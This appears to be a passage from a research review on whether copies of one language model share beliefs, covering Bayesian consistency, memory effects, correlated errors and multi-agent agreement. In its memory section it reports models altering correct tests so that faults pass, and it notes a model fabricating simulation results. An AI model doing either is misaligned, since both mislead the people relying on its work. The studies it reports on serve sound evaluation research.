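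The result most damaging to the idea that shared weights amount to a common prior comes from separate conversations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film's review score reaching various thresholds. A score of at least 95 cannot be more probable than a score of at least 90, the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to one, and two descriptions of one event must get the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, for almost every model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

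The separate conversations had the same weights and evidence and differed only in the questions asked, yet their answers often fit no single distribution. Filbry and colleagues conclude that a model can apply the rules of probability when it sees its earlier answers, but that separate conversations lack a persistent common representation. This suggests that much of a model's coherence comes from the shared text rather than the weights. The violation rates measure how often answers conflict, not how far apart they are, so the instances may still be close to a common prior in Hellman's sense.

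Filbry and colleagues also found conditions under which updating is nearly exact. They invented protein classes and experiments, and gave each model the prior and every likelihood in its prompt. All the models they tested strayed far from the correct posterior without step-by-step reasoning. When allowed to reason, recent open models stayed close to it throughout, and Gemma 4 identified the protein as well as an ideal agent. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a simulation, but sometimes made up results when it couldn't run one. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

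This is good evidence that current models can do Bayesian arithmetic, but weak evidence that their weights contain a prior. In the protein task the prior was in the prompt, so copies of two quite different models would also have shared it. The game of twenty questions in the same study is more relevant, because the model judged the likelihoods itself. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

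Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the tasks that used them. They infer that the models' implicit assumptions about the world are wrong, since exact calculation from good assumptions should give better results. A developer who made every instance calculate explicitly from one prior might therefore get instances that satisfy the theorems but forecast less well.

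### Who or what holds the belief

The discussion so far has treated the instance as what holds beliefs, but this is disputed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites work by the philosophers David Chalmers, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which distinguishes several possible holders of beliefs. Beliefs could belong to the base model, to an instance, or to something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular persona.

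What a common prior would be depends on whether the model or its personas hold the beliefs. If the model holds them, there is only one agent, and its instances are that agent with different information, like the single individual with imperfect recall in the theory of teams. The conflicting answers that Filbry and colleagues collected would then be cases of one agent contradicting itself, not of several agents disagreeing. If personas hold the beliefs, a single instance that writes both sides of a debate may contain two agents, and a hundred instances with the same role may amount to one agent. The pessimistic reviewer and the optimistic manager would be different agents, and we would have no more reason to expect them to share a prior than to expect it of two people.

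Goldstein and Lederman summarize a view on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, beliefs belong to whichever unit's actions can be predicted well in this way, and experiments can help to find that unit. Smolin and Wilder asked several models sixteen differently worded questions about each case, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case predicted the held-out answers well, which is some reason to speak of beliefs at all.

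They then had two models reason about a case five separate times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same piece. Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of a model tend to have similar beliefs, and that it is sometimes useful to distinguish them. The result is awkward for the common prior because the answers varied with the reasoning even though the evidence about the patient was the same.

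If beliefs are only whatever best predicts behavior, they need not obey the laws of probability exactly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes a similar point about its own test, which is based on the same averaging rule as the martingale property. It notes that an agent can truthfully report the probabilities it acts on even if they are inconsistent with each other. The theorems about groups, however, require probabilities that come from one distribution.

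### When the earlier stage really existed

Several objections to the common prior assumption are much weaker for copies of one model. Gul objected that the assumption describes nothing without a real earlier stage, before agents receive different information. Copies have had such a stage, because software often starts several instances from one copied transcript. Until their contexts diverge, the instances have the same weights and text, and so the same probabilities. Anyone with access to the model can measure those probabilities later by running it on the shared text again. The objection that people receive different sensory data from birth does not apply to copies. Hanson's requirement that agents with different priors disagree about the origins of those priors does not apply either, because swapping the weights of two copies would change nothing.

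Shared weights reduce, but do not remove, the worry that agents may not know their common prior. An instance that knows another runs on the same weights can ask itself what it would conclude from the other's evidence. But it may predict its own answer wrongly, particularly if half of the variation in answers depends on how the reasoning happens to go.

A shared starting point leads to a common prior only if every instance has since updated by Bayes' rule. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos proved that errors in processing information are equivalent to differences in priors, so instances that start together but update badly can behave like agents with different priors. Economists who doubt the common prior assumption for people mostly doubt that people started in the same place. Instances that share weights did start in the same place, so the question for them is whether they have updated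 correctly since.

Developers can reduce that doubt by putting more information in the shared text. If the transcript the instances share before separating includes the build failure rate and the reliability of the logs, each instance has an explicit prior to calculate from, as in the protein task. Filbry and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems doing science carry a written record of current probabilities from one conversation to the next.

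## How far the beliefs of instances differ in experiments

Instances of one model begin with identical weights, so only what happens to them afterwards can make their probabilities differ. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a conceptual paper on populations of small language models, lists random sampling, different contexts and different histories as the ways identical copies diverge. Researchers have measured the effects of all three, and others have measured how often copies make the same mistakes. Copies give noticeably different answers to the same question, yet they tend to go wrong on the same questions.

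### One number behind sixteen answers

Comparing the beliefs of two instances requires a way to measure a belief. Smolin and Wilder asked sixteen questions about each case so that their measure would not depend on the wording of one question. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three settings. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. One question asked for a numerical probability, two offered a choice of five degrees or ranges of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision.

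Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One question might be whether to screen a patient under a rule that requires screening if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another might be whether to take a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. A third might be whether to screen the patient if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that maximizes expected points would answer yes to all three if its probability of disease were above 20%, and no to all three if it were below.

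Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case, using a statistical model in which a higher number makes "yes" more likely. They inferred it from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version with two numbers per case did no better. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance, so it is a fairly good measure of what such a model acts on. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, but this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

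### Different reasoning about the same case

To compare instances, Smolin and Wilder ran Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each setting. For each case, the model wrote five pieces of reasoning without being told to give a number. Each piece started a separate branch, in which the model stated a probability five times. This produced 750 probabilities per model and setting.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in a case's answers that lies between branches. Suppose the branches' average probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the answers within each branch also have a standard deviation of 0.10. Each source then contributes a variance of 0.01 (0.10 squared) to a total of 0.02, so the intraclass correlation is 0.5. Two answers from the same branch would typically differ by about 0.14, and two from different branches by about 0.20. The correlation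 would be 0 if the reasoning that came first made no difference to the answers, and 1 if all the answers within each branch were the same.

The measured intraclass correlations were typically around 0.5. The intraclass correlation is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are. It would also be 0.5 if the standard deviations within and between groups were both 0.01, and then any two instances would agree closely.

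A larger experiment tested how well one branch's answers predict another's. The two models wrote twenty pieces of reasoning for each case and answered all sixteen questions after each one. Answers from the same branch sometimes predicted an answer much better than answers from a different branch did. Both models are weaker than today's best, and the stronger models in the study were more consistent across questions, so the result could differ for stronger models.

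*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of AI agents on the same programming tasks and found that the runs typically diverged within the first few tokens (words or pieces of words). They diverged even at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make a model always choose the most probable token. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then chose different strategies and ended with opposite results.

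A small difference in probability can produce opposite decisions when a case is close. With the build example's utilities, an instance that puts the probability of failure at 0.32 ships the build, and one that puts it at 0.35 holds it. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested models on retail cases in which the store's policy was ambiguous. Over three runs on 98 cases, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 69.5% of the time and GPT-5 only 34.2%. Different OpenAI models agreed with each other 21.1% of the time. These cases were ambiguous by design, so the figures are weak evidence of how often instances disagree on ordinary ones, but they do show that instances with identical weights can decide differently when their instructions are ambiguous.

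### What instances look up

An instance with search tools also chooses its own evidence, partly at random. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a working system that answers questions about software products by searching their documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each, with the same model, documents and settings. Each question was labelled with a page that contained the answer. Individual runs found that page 61.5% of the time. At least one of the ten runs found it for 69.4% of questions, but all ten found it for only 50.9%. So for nearly one question in five, some instances found the page and others did not.

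Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of answers to the same question, about 33,000 pairs in all. In 8,092 of them, or about a quarter, the two answers did not convey the same thing. They then looked for the first step at which the two runs had acted differently:

| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches | 43.9% |
| Final wording, after otherwise matching steps | 18.0% |
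| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps taken | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The number of searches that an instance launched in its first round accounted for 20.1% of the pairs on its own. Asked about one product's administration and usage reports, for example, one run began with four searches, including one about audit logs, while another began with three about reports. (These shares depend on how different two searches must be to count as different.)

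Most of this variation is compatible with a common prior, because instances that read different pages have different private evidence. The 185 pairs in which both runs followed the same steps but made directly contradictory factual claims are harder to explain. A model that gives a claim close to even odds might assert either side at random, but its answer would then convey more confidence than the model has, and another instance that relied on it would mistake a random choice for a finding.

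### What instances discuss and read

Conversation and reading can change an instance's answers much more than sampling appears to. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* by giving a model a question or a choice of actions, having it complete a task that added text to its context, and then giving it the same question or choice again.

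Some tasks were deliberate attempts to change the model's mind. Two models from different developers discussed a moral dilemma or a request that one of them would refuse on safety grounds. They either debated it from opposite sides, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds using a prescribed technique. In the other tasks, any influence was incidental. The model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or searched the web for material on a political topic and wrote a report. It then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. To measure behavior, the researchers gave the model tasks in which different actions implied different positions. For example, a model asked about banning single-use plastics had to choose between plastic and reusable utensils.

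The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, first for stated positions and then for behavior. The persuasion column is for the technique of presenting relevant facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
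| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Deliberate persuasion had much larger effects than reading for most models, though the comparison isn't exact because the two tasks used different questions. Reading moved stated positions toward the politics of the text, and conservative texts moved them further, probably because the models started out more progressive and had more room to move that way. Web research changed stated positions less, perhaps because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries of what they found.

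In the persuasion task, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while behavior continued to change as the conversation went on. When models read conservative texts, the changes generally grew as the length increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. When they read progressive texts, they usually changed early or not at all.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the added text. A model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes appear to shift even without the added text, and GPT-5 gave consistent answers in only about a third of the ambiguous cases in *DRIP-R*. A changed position on a moral dilemma may also reflect a change in values, which Bayes' rule does not cover, rather than in probabilities.

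Some of the shifts could be rational Bayesian updates. If a persuader supplies facts the model did not have, the model should take them into account, while allowing for the persuader having chosen only facts that favor one side. But the persuasion technique made little difference to how often GPT-5 changed its stated position. It did so in 72.7% of cases after relevant facts, 65.7% after appeals to empathy, 64.4% after endorsements by high-status people and 60.8% after appeals to values. Endorsements can be evidence if the endorsers know the subject, but appeals to empathy usually contain much less evidence. The similar figures suggest that the model was responding mainly to the pressure or direction of the conversation.

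Geng and colleagues tested the reading effect more directly by hiding the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topic. In a small test with three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full texts. The rate was also 90% when they hid the 200 most relevant sentences, and 76.7% when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant. Across both models in the test and both kinds of text, hiding relevant sentences sometimes reduced the shift and sometimes increased it.

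One paper concludes that the overall framing of a text affects a model's beliefs more than the text's specific information about the topic. This counts against a Bayesian explanation but doesn't rule one out, because a general argument for small government is relevant to gun control even if it never mentions guns. But a model that already knew a well-known book from its training data should learn very little by reading it again.

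### Notes that last into later sessions

An instance's context normally disappears when the session ends, along with any effect it had on the instance's answers. Geng and colleagues measured positions immediately after each task, so their results don't show how long the changes last. Persistent memory can carry such effects into new sessions, even when the saved notes are irrelevant to the new task.

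Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had several Claude models talk with users who wanted a particular kind of feedback. Some users described a painful event and asked for kindness. Others described a setback, such as a failed exam, that they blamed on feedback that had missed their mistakes. The model could save notes about the conversation. In a fresh session, the same model judged the user's work, either with its notes or without them. The table shows some of the larger changes along with more typical ones:

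| Model | User had asked for | Later judgment | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | kindness | missed the error in a wrong math solution | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | kindness | missed the error in a wrong math solution | 15.6% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | kindness | preferred the user's poem when it was the weaker one | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | rigor | preferred the user's poem when it was the stronger one | 55% | 24% |
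| Opus 4.7 | rigor | claimed to find flaws in a sound argument | about 1% | 60.5% |

The notes recorded what the user wanted and contained nothing about the math solution or the poem. A user who has failed an exam may be slightly more likely to make mistakes, but that could not justify an increase from 1% to 60%.

Some of these differences may reflect tact, since an instance that knows a user is upset might notice an error and not mention it. Liang and colleagues also had the models grade proofs of olympiad problems on a four-point scale, which leaves less room for tact. Notes about kindness raised the grades of flawed proofs for only two of the five models, by 0.18 and 0.11 of a grade. Notes about rigor lowered the grades of strong proofs for all five, by at most about 0.21 of a grade. The grades changed less than the feedback did, which suggests that part of the change in feedback came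 from what the instances chose to tell the user.

Effects can also build up over several sessions. In another experiment, models repaired outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do, and kept notes on how they had done it. They then faced a situation where the test was correct and the software was broken. In 3.2% of cases without notes, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. This rose to 54.2% with notes from one earlier session and 82.3% with notes from ten, but was only 0.8% with full transcripts of the same ten sessions.

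Two instances with the same history can behave very differently depending on whether they carry notes or the original transcript. The models' notes tended to be broader than the events they described. When users in a related experiment told the model to skip confirmation during a routine chore, between 69% and 94% of the notes turned this into a standing rule. But in some tasks that involved acting on a batch of decisions, transcripts led to as many unsafe actions as notes did.

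*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) examined memory over a longer period. The researchers ran fifty agents on one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in a simulated world with three social-media platforms. Each agent had a fixed character description and wrote its own memory. At several points over 65 simulated hours, the researchers copied the agents, swapped either the character descriptions or the memories of two copies, and gave the copies personality tests.

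Researchers swapped either the descriptions of two agents or their memories and conversation records. Across twenty pairs, both kinds of swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward the donor, and the memory swap moved it slightly further. After the researchers swapped memories and restarted the world, the recipient behaved like the donor from its next turn on. All twenty pairs involved the same donor, an agent with an extremely authoritarian character, so the result may be weaker for more ordinary agents. The personality tests also measure dispositions rather than probabilities. Even so, the experiment shows that text an instance wrote earlier can affect its behavior about as much as the instructions it started with.

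Whether these effects persist seems to depend mostly on whether the text does. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent's description of itself changed while it accumulated memories. When the experimenter restored the original description but kept the memories, nearly all of the change in the agent's outputs remained. The evidence is thin, since the figures come from a single run with each of two small models. But *Layered Mutability* also notes that clearing the memories as well returns the model to exactly the input it started with, so any remaining difference can only be noise.

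Memory can also go wrong without any misleading notes. *MemoryArena* (2026) tested agents on tasks that continue over several sessions, and found that their performance declined as the tasks went on. The paper interprets this as "belief drift", meaning that small errors in an agent's picture of the task accumulate until they dominate its decisions. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions about past sessions, and it still failed 36 of them. Automated judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these failures were drift, in which the model used a wrong value for something instead of the right one. Drift accounted for 10 of 14 failures on questions that combined several sessions. Human annotators tend to identify fewer cases of drift than the automated judges do.

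These two papers compare an agent's beliefs with the truth, not with another instance's beliefs. Two copies will drift apart if the errors in their memories are random, because each accumulates different ones. But if the errors are systematic, the copies may drift in the same direction and still agree closely as both become less accurate.

### Errors that instances have in common

The size of the systematic part is clearest in work on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1. They then split each error into the model's average error on that problem, which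 all its copies share, and the remainder, which is specific to each copy.

For the median model, the shared part accounted for 0.906 of the variance. This is also an intraclass correlation, but here the groups are problems and not branches of reasoning. It limits what more copies can achieve. If a fraction ρ of the variance is shared, then N copies have the same average squared error as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

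independent ones. Thirty copies with a ρ of 0.906 are therefore worth 30/27.3, or about 1.10. However many copies there are, the number can't exceed 1/0.906, which is also about 1.10. Combining thirty copies reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and had averaged zero on each problem, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

The copies did not influence each other. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for each problem and run, the remaining errors of two copies were practically uncorrelated. *Cognitive Cells* compares this to measuring a voltage with many voltmeters of the same factory model. Averaging the readings removes their random errors but not the calibration error that all the meters share.

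All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which pulled their estimates toward roughly one million. This pattern explained only 17% of the shared error for the median model, and the rest consisted of errors specific to each problem. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain much of the shared error either. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the problems, and removing those problems changed the average error by about 5%.

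Different models also shared many errors. Answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591 in their errors, so thirty such answers would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. The pattern is not limited to estimation or to small models:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed on one benchmark, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.
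- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

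The forecasting result is harder to interpret than the others because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose two forecasters each give a build a 0.30 chance of failing, which is the best estimate anyone could make, and the build then fails. Both have an error of 0.70 in the same direction. If two forecasters always gave the same well-judged probabilities, their errors would be perfectly correlated. Correlated forecasting errors therefore reflect both shared misjudgment and events that nobody could have foreseen. The range for human forecasters also comes from earlier work, not from the same 568 questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller or larger than it appears.

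### How answers can differ while errors agree

Suppose that a city uses a billion liters of water in a given period, and that one copy of a model estimates 2 million liters and another estimates 600,000. The estimates differ by more than a factor of three, but both are at least 500 times too low. In powers of ten, their errors are −2.7 and −3.2, so they differ by 0.5 and share an error of about 3. Someone who looked only at this question would think the two instances had different opinions, but comparing their errors over hundreds of questions would show that they were nearly always wrong in the same way.

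The first intraclass correlation concerns variation among a model's answers to one case, while the second concerns variation in errors over many problems. Less than a tenth of the variation in errors was between answers to the same problem. If reasoning accounted for half of that share, it would account for less than 5% of the total variance. This illustrates how the two results can fit together but is not an estimate, because the studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

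Copies also had less opportunity to diverge in the Fermi experiment. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and one of the two prompt versions asked for the number before the explanation, so the explanation could not affect it. But greater variety among copies does not necessarily make their errors less alike. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models, the typical spread of answers within a team of ten more than quadrupled, while the team's error changed by about 1% at most.

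Alisch and colleagues found a similar combination in behavior when they ran their simulated world ten times from the same starting conditions. The agents' histories differed from run to run, yet 32 of 37 measures of the whole society, such as how densely its members were connected, were stable across runs. Some pairs of agents formed lasting relationships in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. This second result held only in the main configuration, with one model and one set of characters.

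Shared errors, like similar forecasts, are only weak evidence of a common prior. On Fermi problems, errors have a correlation of about 0.59 between models from different developers, which do not share weights, and 0.91 between copies of one model. Shared weights therefore cannot explain most of the resemblance, only the increase from 0.59 to 0.91. That increase greatly reduces the gain from asking several copies, but we can't tell from it whether the copies' probabilities for related events fit one distribution.

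## Whether instances that exchange messages come to agree

When copies of one model give different answers, a developer can let them exchange messages. This might lead them to the same answer, and it might let each copy use what the others have seen, but either can happen without the other. Aumann's theorem and Aaronson's bound guarantee only agreement, which can be of little use. For example, two agents who each see one of two fair coins both start with a probability of 1/2 that the coins match, so exchanging their estimates never tells them whether the coins do match.

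### Track records instead of a prior

The classical results assume that agents share a prior and update it perfectly, which instances of a model do only roughly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a condition on each agent's track record. Each day, two agents with different data consider a new case, such as whether tonight's build will fail. They take turns announcing a probability until two successive announcements are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

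The condition is called conversation calibration. B is conversation-calibrated if the build failed on 70% of the days when A announced 0.5 and B then replied 0.7, and if B's reply likewise matches the failure rate for every other pair of numbers in every round. A must meet the same condition when it replies to B.

Suppose A announces 0.5 on 100 days, B replies 0.7 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half, and builds fail at the rates B states. A forecast's squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A's average squared error is 0.25 and B's is 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of 0.2, the distance between B's forecasts and A's. A calibrated reply always lowers the average squared error by the average squared distance between the two announcements. Since the error can't fall below 0, large disagreements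 can't last. Aaronson's proof uses the same counting argument.

Over enough days, the parties therefore agree to within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Aaronson's bound is the same, except that δ is a probability under the prior instead of a fraction of days. The final forecasts are also more accurate than either party's first forecasts, and the improvement grows with the length of the conversation.

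A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior always meets the condition, so the condition is weaker than the one it replaces. However, both parties must learn the outcome each day, and the guarantee applies over many days, not to a single conversation. Collina and colleagues also give a procedure that turns any forecasting model into one that approximately meets the condition with any partner. It treats the model as a black box, so a developer could apply it to instances without changing their weights.

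The parties can exchange recommendations, such as "ship" or "hold", instead of probabilities. They then need at most 1/(εδ) rounds, where ε is the most utility that either expects to lose by taking the other's recommendation. In a larger group, one party must be calibrated with each of the others, but the others need only be calibrated with that party. This would suit a system in which one instance coordinates the rest.

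The later *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition on forecasting rules under which the agreed forecasts are as good as forecasts made from everyone's data. Whenever some rule that uses both parties' data beats a constant forecast, some rule that uses only one party's data must also beat it, even if only slightly. The two coins violate this condition, because seeing only one coin doesn't help predict whether they match.

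Linear rules, which add up weighted pieces of data, satisfy this condition. If a weighted sum of both parties' data is correlated with the outcome, at least one party's share of the sum must be too. Perfect Bayesians who agree are therefore at least as accurate as the best linear rule on their combined data, whatever their common prior. For the coins, the best linear rule always predicts 1/2, so the guarantee holds but is useless. It is much more useful for instances whose clues are each informative alone than for instances whose clues are informative only in combination.

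### The cost of having no common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, keeps agents who update perfectly but lets them start from different priors. The agents know each other's initial information partitions. For each of M tasks, N agents want their expectations of some quantity to be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. If no task has more than D possible states, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

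MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one task and two agents, this is D + 1/(ε²δ²). Aaronson's bound has no D term, so D comes from starting without a common prior. D can be large, because a task with twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. These are worst-case limits, and actual conversations may be far shorter.

The D term comes from splitting cells. An informative announcement splits one of the listener's cells, and each split helps remove the loops that Hellman and Samet showed can prevent a common prior. In the example with the tests and the server, A and B have two cells each. If B learned enough to tell apart the two states in column 1, the total would rise from four cells to five and there would be no loop, so any beliefs the agents held would fit some common prior. They could then finish the conversation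 as Aaronson's agents do.

But agents can only reveal what they have observed. Lipman's owner and buyer have no private evidence, so they could announce their valuations forever without either learning anything, and would still disagree. The bound therefore seems to hold only for agents with enough private evidence to reveal.

Nayebi also proves that, for some tasks, any method of reaching agreement needs at least a number of bits proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε), even when the agents have a common prior. The dependence on M, the number of tasks, is convincing because each task has its own separate data. The dependence on N², where N is the number of agents, is less convincing because the proof adds up what each pair of agents must exchange. One agent could instead collect everybody's numbers and send back the total, and the traffic would then grow roughly in proportion to N.

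All this assumes that computation takes no time. When agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, Nayebi's procedure may need time that grows exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks.

### Facts that instances do not mention

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups pool information. Everyone in the group knows some facts that favor a wrong option, and each member also knows a fact that nobody else does. Only the combined facts show which option is right. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models.

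In one task, four agents must choose where to send evacuees. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. The right answer is North Hill, which also has a driveway.

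Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Discussion usually helped. On three tasks, it raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for an agent with all the facts. Human groups did better on the same tasks, improving from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

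Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 tasks, they compared free discussion with two alternatives. In one, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, and then the agents decided. In the other, the software attached all of each agent's information to its first message.

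| Model | Free discussion | Exchange, then decide | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | not tested |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they failed to bring them up. Asking for openness achieved less. On the three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Discussion added 35 percentage points with three agents but less than one point with seven, although the tasks also differed between group sizes.

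The scores show how badly a group can do, but they don't measure how often that happens. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that its agents nearly always got wrong before talking. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% after discussion. It dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The results also do not contradict the finding of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis that exchanging exact probabilities nearly always reveals the evidence. The agents in their model know what each of the others might have observed, but the agents in these tasks start without knowing that anyone has different facts. An instance that assumes the others have read the same text will take their agreement as confirmation.

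### Debates between copies

Copies that have the same text have no private facts to pool, so it is less obvious what they could gain from talking. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models a debate in which each agent sees the others' answers and shifts its belief toward the common ones. If an agent's belief already equals the average of the others', as one would expect of copies, its expected belief in the correct answer does not change from round to round. Measured accuracy in actual debates was also essentially flat. In this model, the gains come from voting. If each copy has a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, a majority of five independent copies is right about 68% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time.

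The model leaves out the content of the arguments. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the model with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which one response that strongly fits the right idea raises the group's expected accuracy in the next round. Debate could then help copies that recognize good arguments, even if they rarely produce them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can strengthen this ability to recognize good arguments.

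Changed answers are a poor measure of whether debate has worked. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents exam questions on which they disagreed. Agents changed their answers in 37% of cases when they reconsidered without seeing the others' responses. Exchanging full reasoning made individual agents more accurate, but the majority vote was no better than after separate reconsideration, and the exchange used 57% more tokens. When one of the others had the correct answer, agents adopted it more often than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

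Agents can also agree because of pressure from a majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time, but that majorities discouraged agents from correcting errors on their own.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested whether agents would give up a correct answer to agree with their peers. An agent first completed a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", and the experiment continued only if it was right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer in 8% of cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%. A single peer rarely caused a switch.

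Ni and Zou also looked for the unstated country, Spain, in the agents' internal activity at the moment they gave in, using a method that translates this activity into the words a model is close to producing. In three of the four models, Spain was among the top candidates clearly more often than an unrelated country. When the agent's earlier answer was hidden, this was true of all four models, and Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%. These results suggest that some agents adopted the group's answer without giving up the premise that contradicts it, and that the stated consensus therefore overstates how far their beliefs had converged. They do not prove that the agents still believed the answer was Madrid, since a model can work out "Spain" from the question alone.

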